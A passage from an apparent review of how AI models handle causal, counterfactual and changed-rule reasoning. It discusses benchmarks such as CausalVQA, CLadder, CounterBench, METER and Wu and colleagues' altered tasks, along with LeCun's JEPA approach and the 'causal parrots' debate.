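The true gaps are probably smaller. No participant saw both versions of a question, so the human figures appear to be for single answers. People scored about 60% on the hard questions, which would fall to about 36% if they had to get two independent answers right. Models scored 10–12% lower under the paired rule than on single answers, so scoring people and models the same way might cut Gemini's overall deficit from 23 points to around 12. Foss and colleagues also gave Gemini only ten frames per clip and turned off its thinking mode. The difference between question types is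 harder to attribute to these conditions, because they applied to every type.

Some questions also fit their labels poorly. One example of an easy counterfactual is whether another ball is available if the player's ball gets away. Another ball is lying on the blue floor near the wall, so a model mainly has to spot it. Foss and colleagues acknowledge that a strong model or a person can answer a number of questions from a single frame.

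Models still show similar weaknesses on newer tests. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) finds that leading models often give plausible but wrong answers about physical causes, and *CaST-Bench* (2026) finds that current models have trouble with questions that require linking several clues into a chain of causes.

### LeCun's case for predicting representations

Yann LeCun argues that scaling up language models will not produce human-level intelligence. He thinks systems should learn mostly by observing the world and making abstract predictions of what they will observe, leaving out unimportant detail. He left Meta in 2025 and has since launched a company, AMI Labs, to pursue this idea, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

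Suppose a video shows a car driving past a tree on a windy day. A system that predicts every pixel is penalised for each misplaced leaf, although nobody could predict where the leaves would go. The alternative is a system that predicts a summary of the scene, which can leave out the leaves and keep the car. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained two networks together. The encoder, E, turns the visible parts into a representation, which is a list of numbers for each small patch. The predictor, P, then estimates the representation of the hidden parts. In simplified form, training reduces the error

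|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|,

where x is the video with parts missing, y is the complete video, and E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The error counts only the hidden patches. If the correct representation of a patch were (2, 5, 1) and the prediction were (2, 4, 3), the error would be 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

With this design, an encoder that turned every video into zeros would make prediction perfect but teach the system nothing. To prevent this, training never adjusts E′ directly. Its weights are a running average of the encoder's earlier weights, so training can't adjust both networks together to produce the same uninformative output.

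V-JEPA 2 has also controlled robots. Assran and colleagues froze the trained encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot video that included the robot's movements. The robot is given a picture of the goal, and the predictor estimates where each of many possible movements would lead. The robot makes the movement that should bring it closest to the goal, then repeats this. Meta reports success rates of 65–80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new places. This is probably the best evidence for LeCun's view, since the system uses its predictions to choose actions and needed little robot data.

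Results on tests of physical understanding are weaker. On MVPBench, a language model connected to V-JEPA 2's encoder got 44.5% of pairs right, about what a model would get if it judged each video separately with 67% accuracy. This was the best result for a model of its size. People score between 85% and 95% on each of Meta's three benchmarks. Foss and colleagues did not test V-JEPA 2 on CausalVQA.

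On the older IntPhys test, the original V-JEPA, which predicts representations, scored 98.3%, and VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored 59.4%. But Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues also class as a pixel predictor, reached 85.4%, nearly as high as V-JEPA 2, so the test is not strong evidence for predicting representations. On the harder IntPhys 2, the probes in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* did about as well on models trained to generate video as on encoders, including V-JEPA 2, so LeCun's approach has no clear advantage there.

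It is also uncertain what surprise measures. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) objects that researchers usually combine the prediction error over large areas of the picture or long periods, so a high total might come from a moving shadow rather than from the ball that passed through a brick. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a later JEPA system shows more surprise when an object suddenly jumps to another place, but only in three simple simulated environments.

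Some researchers doubt that watching video is enough to learn intuitive physics, whatever the system predicts, and the opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) makes this case. A child learns about solid objects partly by pushing them, dropping them and bumping into them, but a video shows only what somebody else did.

### The case for larger general models

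Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to bring large gains on IntPhys 2, without a new design like LeCun's. They base this on how fast general models have improved at other visual tasks. GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. Khoja also co-wrote a paper that defines AGI, and his article with Hiscott defends that paper's framework.

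These are large gains in so short a time, but neither test is about whether an event is physically possible. Some more direct evidence comes from the held-out part of IntPhys 2, where Gemini 2.5 Flash came within a third of a point of V-JEPA 2, although it was not designed around predicting video. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* also reports that training existing models on explanations that follow the correct chain of causes substantially improved their accuracy. If that improvement carries over to unfamiliar kinds of scenes, better training may be enough.

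Larger models could also improve their scores without understanding video any better. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out physical quantities from videos and found that the models relied more on remembered facts than on what the video showed. Larger models remember more facts, which would help them answer how fast a car usually travels, but not whether the ball in a particular video went through a brick.

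A fair test of LeCun's claim would train two models of the same size on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict representations, and compare them on the held-out clips. The most useful evidence for the opposing view would be scores from successive general models on those clips. Meta's *Leaderboard* already accepts such submissions for IntPhys 2 and CausalVQA, and the answers are private, so a developer could not train a model on them.

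## Counterfactual questions with a known causal model

To answer a counterfactual question about a video, a system first has to work out how the objects in it behave. Many researchers remove that step by describing the causes in words, equations or code. A program can then compute the right answer, and the system's errors are more likely to come from reasoning than from perception. Most of this work uses the theory of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

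### One student and three questions

Suppose a school offers an hour of tutoring a week. X is the number of hours a student takes, and Y is how many points above the national average the student scores in an exam. U stands for everything else that affects the score, such as ability and sleep. Suppose also that

Y = 2X + U

and that U averages 0 over the whole school. Half the students take the hour. They tend to be the keener ones, so U averages 1 among them and −1 among the rest.

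Ines took the hour and scored 5. The answer to a question about going without tutoring depends on its level.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What do students who take no tutoring score on average? | −1 |
| Intervention | What would students score on average if the school cancelled tutoring? | 0 |
| Counterfactual | What would Ines have scored without tutoring? | 3 |

The first answer is low because students who skip tutoring are less keen. Tutored students average 3 and the others average −1, so someone who compared the two groups would conclude that an hour of tutoring raises scores by four points, twice its real effect. Cancelling tutoring removes this problem, because keen students then go without it too and U averages 0. Pearl writes this as do(X = 0), to distinguish setting a variable from seeing its value.

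The answer for Ines takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the unobserved factor from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, her U is 3.
2. Intervention: change the cause, here by setting X to 0, and keep U as it was.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome, which is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

Anyone who skips abduction must use the average U and gets 0, which is right for the school as a whole but wrong for Ines.

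The equation for Y is part of a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable it explains. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and from unobserved factors. The model also includes the probability of each value of the unobserved factors. A full model of the school would include an equation for X, in which keenness makes students sign up. Cancelling tutoring means replacing that equation with X = 0.

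Without the equations, even a perfect experiment may not answer a counterfactual question. Suppose researchers give a drug to a random half of a large group of patients, and 50% recover in each half. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent the recovery of everyone else. Both possibilities produce the same trial results. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case, and would have stayed ill in the second.

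### CLadder and its shortcut

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023, and it became one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning in language models. A program chooses a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), some probabilities and a type of question, then turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question. The original set had about 10,000 questions across all three levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes it as highly challenging for the models of the time.

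Scores have since risen from slightly above chance to over 90% for current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that these high scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions give the probability of an outcome with and without some treatment and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. The correct method may require adjusting for a third variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome, as keenness did with tutoring, but in CLadder just comparing the two given probabilities nearly always gives the right answer.

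Clarke and colleagues tested how well such patterns predict the answers by training a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. It answered 87% correctly. When they removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

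A statistician given a question without the graph would probably compare the two probabilities as well, so the second experiment is better evidence that CLadder rarely requires the graph than that models cannot use one. Models may also have seen CLadder questions in training, because copies have been public since 2023. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four scored above 80%, up from between 52% and 64%. Only the companies that build the leading models know whether those models were trained on similar questions. Clarke and colleagues consider this likely, but CLadder cannot distinguish a model that learned the patterns from one that reasons correctly.

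### Near chance on CounterBench

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions, all of them counterfactual. Events have invented names such as "Ziklo", so a model cannot rely on what it knows about the world. In a simplified example, Ziklo causes Kelp, Kelp and Trunt together cause Vemp, and Trunt occurred. The question is whether Vemp would occur without Ziklo. The answer is "no", because Kelp would not occur. The real questions have five to nine events, and half the answers are "yes".

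Chen and colleagues tested ten models, the newest from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them under four methods.

| Model | Question alone | CLadder's prompt | CoIn prompt | Outside solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 | 51.8 |
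| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 | 52.8 |

Only Gemini 1.5 Flash scored clearly above chance when given the question alone. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. Two doctoral students who specialise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

CoIn is a prompt that spells out a procedure, with worked examples. The model lists the stated facts, infers the conditions behind them, makes the change, works forward one event at a time and checks its steps. Four of the models did poorly on the plain questions but reached about 90% with CoIn, so the reasoning was not beyond them. They apparently did not carry out the procedure unless the prompt included it. None of the ten was a reasoning model, and a reasoning model might well follow such steps on its own.

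Clarke and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on CLadder do no better than chance on CounterBench. This is easy to believe of small models fine-tuned on CLadder, but it would be surprising for the leading reasoning models, given how well 2024 models did with CoIn.

### Questions with a hidden factor

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) object that CounterBench and many other tests let models skip abduction. If a question states everything relevant, a model has no unobserved factor to infer. It can change the input and compute forward, so the question is an interventional one worded as a counterfactual. They make the same objection to tasks with changed rules, such as arithmetic in base nine.

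Their own questions use short Python functions with a visible input x and a hidden input r. In one of them, r is a whole number from 2 to 8, and the function works as follows:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, it returns x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r × x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the function returned 23 when x was 20. Then r must have been 3, because 20 + 3 = 23 and the second rule would have given at least 100. Had x been 10, the function would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. In the interventional version of the question, the model is told that r is 3, so it only has to compute 3 − 10.

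Other functions have longer chains of conditions, three hidden inputs, or while loops, which repeat a calculation until a condition fails. Several hidden values may fit the observed output. Suppose a function multiplies x by r and returns the remainder after division by 6, and it returned 4 when x was 2. Then r could be 2, 5 or 8. If x had been 3, these values would give 0, 3 and 0, so the full answer is "0 or 3". A model that answers only "0" gets an F1 of 0.67 but fails the stricter measure, which requires the exact set.

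Vashishtha and colleagues also wrote word problems with a hidden quantity. Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total. What would 11 have cost? The discounted price of six trays is

6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88,

which leaves $3.00 in fees, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would have cost

11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

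The interventional version of the problem simply states the fee.

Vashishtha and colleagues report that the accuracy of strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, fell by 25–40% from interventional to counterfactual questions. On the word problems, GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6% and Llama 3.3 70B from 95.1% to 82.2%. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the counterfactual code questions.

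| Model | Short conditions | Long conditions | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 62.6 | 44.8 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 63.5 | 53.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 95.9 | 51.9 | 84.6 |

The drop reflects more than the difficulty of abduction. A counterfactual question also requires more calculation than its interventional version, which the models had to do without running code, and it may have several right answers. o4-mini was good at inferring one hidden input, even from long conditions, but much worse at inferring three, which leaves many more combinations to check. Asking separately for the hidden values and the new result would show how much each step contributes to the drop.

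### Practising counterfactuals

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained three small Qwen2.5 models on functions with short conditions and tested them on the unfamiliar kinds. They compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it tried many solutions of its own and received a reward when its final answer was exactly right. These are the F1 scores of the model with 7 billion weights.

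| Questions | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conditions (practised) | 38.8 | 75.8 | 81.7 |
| Long conditions | 54.9 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
| Three hidden inputs | 21.6 | 24.9 | 40.3 |
| While loops | 7.3 | 2.5 | 11.2 |

Reinforcement learning carried over to unfamiliar problems better than imitation did. It also improved all three models on the word problems, although they had practised only on code, while imitation did not help. According to the paper's abstract, imitation lowers accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but the scores are mixed, with small gains on two kinds of function and a loss on while loops. Even after reinforcement learning, the three models solved only 5–13% of the while-loop problems, so what they learned was far from a general ability.

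To find out why, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the written solutions for planning and for execution. The models trained by reinforcement learning scored highest on planning and lost marks mostly for calculation errors. Among models without this training, larger ones calculated better but did not plan better, which the researchers interpret as evidence that size does not improve abduction.

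The planning marks are weak evidence because a solution that begins by trying every possible value of r gets the lowest mark. When r has only seven possible values, trying them all is a sound way to do abduction, and most programmers would do it that way.

### Causes described in ordinary prose

Outside such puzzles, people usually learn about causes from a description. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. One passage is about a heart patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while the damage grew. Its questions are what caused the patient's condition, what a procedure to reopen the artery would do, and whether there would have been less damage if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening.

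The first level here means finding a cause in the text, which differs from Pearl's first level, association. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. The scores are percentages, and guessing would get 20%.

| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
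| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

Li and colleagues report overall drops of about 16 points from the first level to the second and 26 points from the first to the third. The drops were smaller for the two newest models, at about 11 and 21 points respectively. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was nearly as good as the others at finding a stated cause but far behind on the other questions.

All three questions are about the same passage, so harder passages can't explain the drop. The questions and wrong options, which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted, still differ between levels, so some of the drop may come from more tempting wrong options. But people's scores fell only about 5 points from the first level to the third, which suggests that the wrong options are not the main cause.

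The errors suggest that models have trouble with reading as well as reasoning. In half of its counterfactual errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose an option that the passage neither stated nor supported. When the researchers marked the relevant parts of the passage, counterfactual scores rose by 4.6 points. The passages were chosen partly for causal links that leading models could not guess without reading the text, so a model that relied on general knowledge would often go wrong.

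Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divide the task into four stages and test each separately, using 11 datasets that include text, images, mathematics and code. The model has to

- identify the variables
- draw the causal graph
- recognise what the question changes
- work out the new outcome

At each stage, the researchers give the model the correct results from earlier stages, so an early mistake cannot affect later scores. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

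Models drew the graph easily, with F1 scores mostly above 90%, but found the last stage, working out the new outcome, much harder. GPT-5's scores on that stage ranged from 88.0% on everyday what-if questions to 69.4% on a set of programming tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranged from 75.2% to 47.3%. Models also struggled to identify mediators, the variables through which a cause has its effect, because the text often leaves them unstated.

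Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with a low-income student who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78. With tutoring, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. Their formula computes study time from tutoring and income, then computes the score from all three. It doesn't use the original score of 78, so another low-income student who scored 60 without tutoring would also get 85, although the lower score suggests that something unobserved was holding that student back. By Pearl's definition, this is an interventional answer about low-income students in general, so the study tests forward reasoning but not abduction.

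### When the system has to find the model

Most of these tests supply the causal model or a description of it. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) instead tests whether a language model can work out the causal model's equations from the results of experiments. Every variable is either 0 or 1. The simplest case has two variables, R and Y. One row of data shows R = 0 and Y = 1, and another shows that Y became 0 when someone set R to 1. The rule "Y is the opposite of R" fits both rows. The benchmark's problems have more variables and more complicated rules.

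A program runs the submitted equations on the data the model was given and on new experiments. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the equations reproduced all the results from both. In the easiest version, the model is given the order in which the variables can affect one another. In the hardest, it is not even told which variables have no causes within the system.

| System | Order given | Order hidden | Starting variables also hidden |
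|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4 | 29.2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 12.0 | 3 |
| bnlearn with a formula fitter | 59.6 | 62.0 | 53 |
| Exact search | 59.6 | 53.6 | 56 |

The last two rows show ordinary search programs that Batzoglou wrote or adapted for these problems. They did much better than the language models, which were among the newest available in spring 2026 but could not use tools or revise their answers. The programs also got many problems wrong, partly because more than one set of equations may fit a limited number of experiments.

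In another version, Batzoglou gave the models a correct set of equations and asked them to produce a different set that fitted the same data and propose an experiment to tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of these problems, but it had found equations that fitted the data on only 11% of the matching original problems. The tasks are not equally hard, because a small edit to the supplied equations was often enough. Still, the difference suggests that models are much better at working with a causal model than at discovering one. ReplaySCM has no hidden factors, so it does not test abduction either.

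### The "causal parrots" argument

Pearl was sceptical of large models well before these results. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, quote his social media remark that such models are "castles in the air" without any foundations. They began the paper partly to find out whether he was right.

The theoretical reason for doubt is the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations alone cannot settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals without causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues give the example of a study that found that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head. In one causal model, eating chocolate increases the number of laureates, while in another, national wealth increases both. Both models can fit the data, but they predict different results if a government handed out free chocolate. More data of the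 same kind would not show which model is right, so the theorem seems to rule out learning about causes by scaling up models that only observe.

Zečević and colleagues think language models can still answer some causal questions, because text contains causal statements as well as observations. A scientist could measure temperature at many altitudes and infer that going higher makes the air colder, but a language model can get the same conclusion from Wikipedia. They conjecture that models answer causal questions correctly when their training text contained the relevant causal facts, and that the models are therefore "causal parrots" that recite these facts without understanding them. This would also explain why models are unreliable, since text contains false causal claims too.

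The argument is strongest for familiar questions. The survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which GPT-4 scored 92% on counterfactual tasks. People have written about many everyday what-ifs, so a model could score well on them by reciting.

The argument is less convincing as a general claim about understanding. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others. Few, for example, have measured the temperature on a mountain. Zečević and colleagues themselves count a system as causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right causal fact, wherever the fact came from, and that includes a system that only repeats facts from its training text.

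### Learning the procedure or running it as code

One reply to the argument is that a model can learn the procedure for answering counterfactuals as well as individual facts. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about what one can infer without causal assumptions, because a question that includes the equations supplies those assumptions. The code questions are the best evidence for this reply. A program generated the functions, so the answers are unlikely to have appeared in any text, yet o4-mini reached an F1 of 95.9% on functions with long conditions, which reciting causal facts cannot easily explain. Models also improved on word problems after training only on code, which suggests that they learned something more general than a set of answers.

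The counterfactual reasoning these models learned is still unreliable. The same o4-mini scored 51.9% with three hidden inputs, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro missed more than a quarter of METER's counterfactual questions. Newer models may do better, but the improvement on CLadder is poor evidence of this because of the shortcuts.

A second reply is that a model doesn't need to do the calculation itself if it can write a program. For the function with r between 2 and 8, a few lines of code would try all seven values, keep those that match what happened, and run the function again with the new x. The search programs in ReplaySCM show how much code can help when the data are already in a table.

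Among these studies, only CounterBench tested this idea directly, and the results were poor. All ten models scored between 47% and 53% with the outside solver. The language model had to classify the question, extract the causal graph and pass both to the solver. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the solver from a published description because its code was not available, and the models were from 2024 or earlier, so this result is weak evidence about a current model that can write, run and correct its own code.

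Code also cannot supply a causal model that nobody knows. A physician might wonder whether her patient would have recovered without a drug when two models fit the trial results. In one, the drug does nothing, and in the other, it helps half the patients and harms the rest. She could run both models, but they would give opposite answers, and she would need to know something about how the drug works to choose between them.

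## Familiar tasks with changed rules

In AI testing, "counterfactual" can also describe a familiar task with one of its usual assumptions changed, such as chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. The model gets the new rule in its prompt, so it does not need Pearl's step of abduction. Researchers use these tasks to test whether a model that does well under the usual rules has learned a general procedure or only a habit that fits those rules.

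### One sum in two bases

In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right, so "10" means nine. The same digits now give 100:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is 10 in base 9. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, which gives 100.

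Converting to base 10 confirms the answer. The two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, which is 100 in base 9.

When adding in base 9, a model that has seen 7 + 2 = 9 thousands of times may write 9 out of habit, although base 9 has no such digit. The procedure is the same as in base 10, which is to add each column and carry when the total reaches the base. Only the base changes.

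### Eleven altered tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks in this way and tested four models of the time, including GPT-4. They also wrote comprehension checks, easier questions whose answers depend on the new rule. For base 9, the model had to name the number that comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. If a model passes the check but fails the task, the failure is probably not due simply to overlooking the instruction.

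The table gives GPT-4's scores on five of the tasks, in percent, when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
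| Judging if chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in a card game | One matching rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 was barely above chance under the new rule. It could always state where the knights and bishops stood, but that is a fairly weak check, because a model can repeat positions from its prompt without being able to use them.

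Familiarity fits the results better than the difficulty of the changed tasks does. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Some sums are harder in base 9. For example, 27 + 62 needs two carries in base 9 and none in base 10. But with randomly chosen digits, the right-hand column needs a carry 44% of the time in base 9 and 45% of the time in base 10, so the difference in carries cannot explain a 60-point drop.

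### Shuffled alphabets

Similar tests use letter-string analogies. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say i j k l should become i j k m. Three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better on average than students on most problems of this kind. In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing training data, and tested it with an invented alphabet instead.

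Lewis and Mitchell (2024) went further in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shuffling 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing the letters with symbols. They showed the new order with each problem. If e and m trade places, and the rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it, a b c d becomes a b c m and i j k l should become i j k e. As a check, they also asked the models to name the letter before or after a given one, which the models could usually do.

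On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. On problems with an added complication, such as a reversed sequence, people averaged 35.8%, and they too did much worse with symbols.

The UCLA researchers had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024). They argued that the shuffled problems require a model to count positions in a list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up letters' positions. It then solved 70 of 120 problems, which was not significantly different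 from human performance, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. GPT-4 with code did about as well on a freshly shuffled alphabet, so it had not memorised the answers.

Running code probably explains only part of the improvement. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. A third version that could reason at length but not run code would have separated the two effects.

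Counting also doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In this task, the solver has to find the pattern in a grid of digits and fill in the one missing cell. GPT-4 scored 81.0% when the missing cell was in the usual bottom-right corner and 47.7% when it could be anywhere, while people scored 71.5% and 77.1%. Yet GPT-4 could say where the missing cell was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores or people's, so the models were sensitive to some unfamiliar features and not others.

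### Changed rules for newer models

All of these models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gave Wu and colleagues' addition prompt to small reasoning models, and its sample answers show them working carefully through 66 + 50 in base 7. One method was to add by columns, treating 6 + 5 as one seven and four left over. Another was to convert the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, add them to get 83, and convert back to 146. Both methods are correct, but the second replaces the unfamiliar task with familiar base-10 addition, so a right answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model can add in base 7 directly.

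Programs with changed rules are a harder test. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models on short and long programs in a simplified version of the language C, with formal rules for what each symbol does. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that the plus sign meant subtraction and 7 + 2 gave 5. Another used symbols from a rare ancient script, which models should not already associate with any operation. Comparing the two helps separate errors caused by a symbol's old meaning from errors caused by the difficulty of learning a new one.

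The best models predicted the final result of up to 90% of programs under the normal rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs grew more complex. The typical program had 19 lines in the simplest group and 794 in the most complex, so the changed rules account for only part of that fall. In a follow-up, open models, including some built for reasoning, also did especially poorly with swapped and invented symbols (*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, 2026).

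Reinforcement learning, which is used to train most reasoning models, does not by itself remove the problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights trained this way scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on problems whose rules contradict known facts. A smaller model trained the same way scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

No one appears to have rerun all 11 of Wu and colleagues' tasks on the leading models of late 2026, so there is no single figure for the remaining gap. The gap has probably shrunk a lot for short sums, which a reasoning model can work out step by step, but published results still show a large one for long programs.

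### Policies with surprising effects

Real events can also contradict familiar expectations. When daycare centres in Israel began fining parents for collecting their children late, parents came late more often, apparently because they treated the fine as a price and no longer felt obliged to be on time. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 policies whose effects researchers have measured and sorted them by whether the finding was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models answered questions about each policy ten times under each of five kinds of prompt, giving 8,000 answers.

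The question was yes-or-no for 14 policies, and the models answered 98.7% correctly. This means little, because the correct answer was always "no". For the other 26, the question was whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. The models got 68.2% right on obvious cases and 69% on counter-intuitive ones, so the counter-intuitive cases were no harder on average.

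Separating the prompts reveals a difference. The last column of this table, which combines the obvious and ambiguous cases, is derived from the study's totals.

| Prompt | Counter-intuitive (8 cases) | Other cases (18 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70.0 | 73 |
| Think step by step | 83.8 | 97 |
| List causes, then predict | 85.0 | 98 |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 64.7 | 48 |
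| Some analysts see no effect | 41.6 | 31 |

Thinking step by step raised accuracy in both groups, by 26.7 points on obvious cases but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. Yanjie He interprets this as a failure to fully overcome intuition. The overall averages were level because the last two prompts lowered accuracy more in the other cases.

Some errors may also come from how the questions are worded. Fines increased lateness, so if a question asks how lateness would have changed without them, the right answer is "decrease". A model that knows the finding but overlooks the "without" will answer "increase". This could explain why models missed more than a quarter of even the easier cases when asked plainly, and why step-by-step reasoning helped so much on those cases.

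There were also only eight counter-intuitive cases. The models did worst on the daycare fines (39%) and on laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns (38%), and researchers still dispute how those laws affect violent crime. The other six cases averaged about 79%, higher than the average for obvious cases. The classification is also uncertain, because three people who checked it agreed only modestly.

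The models also differed a great deal. The table covers only the questions about direction, on which guessing would score 33%.

| Model | All 26 cases | Counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 43.2 |

Only GPT-4.1, the oldest of the four, did worse on the counter-intuitive cases than overall. GPT-5.2 did equally well on both, which is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that its results show a fundamental limitation of current models. GPT-5.2 may have memorized the findings, since the study deliberately chose well-known ones. As evidence against this, the study reports that accuracy did not rise with how often other researchers had cited a finding, but 40 cases are too few to rule out a link.

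### What a drop shows

People also do worse under unfamiliar rules, as they did on the harder symbol problems. Wu and colleagues expect people to do as well as usual given plenty of time to think and check, but they did not test this. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence of recitation until we know how large it is and whether practice removes it.

An early Claude model scored 98.7% in base 10 but 0.9% in base 9, and it got fewer than half of the base-9 checks right, which is what nearly pure recitation might look like. GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 is too high to be nearly pure recitation. When its prompt included worked examples, its base-9 score rose to 79.7% with four examples and 88.4% with sixteen, and its base-8 score reached 99.9%. Base 9 has more than 5,000 possible pairs of two-digit numbers, so sixteen examples could not have supplied the answers. GPT-4 evidently had most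 of the procedure already but did not use it reliably without examples. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining 11-point gap between base 9 and base 10, and on the shrinking benefit of each extra example.

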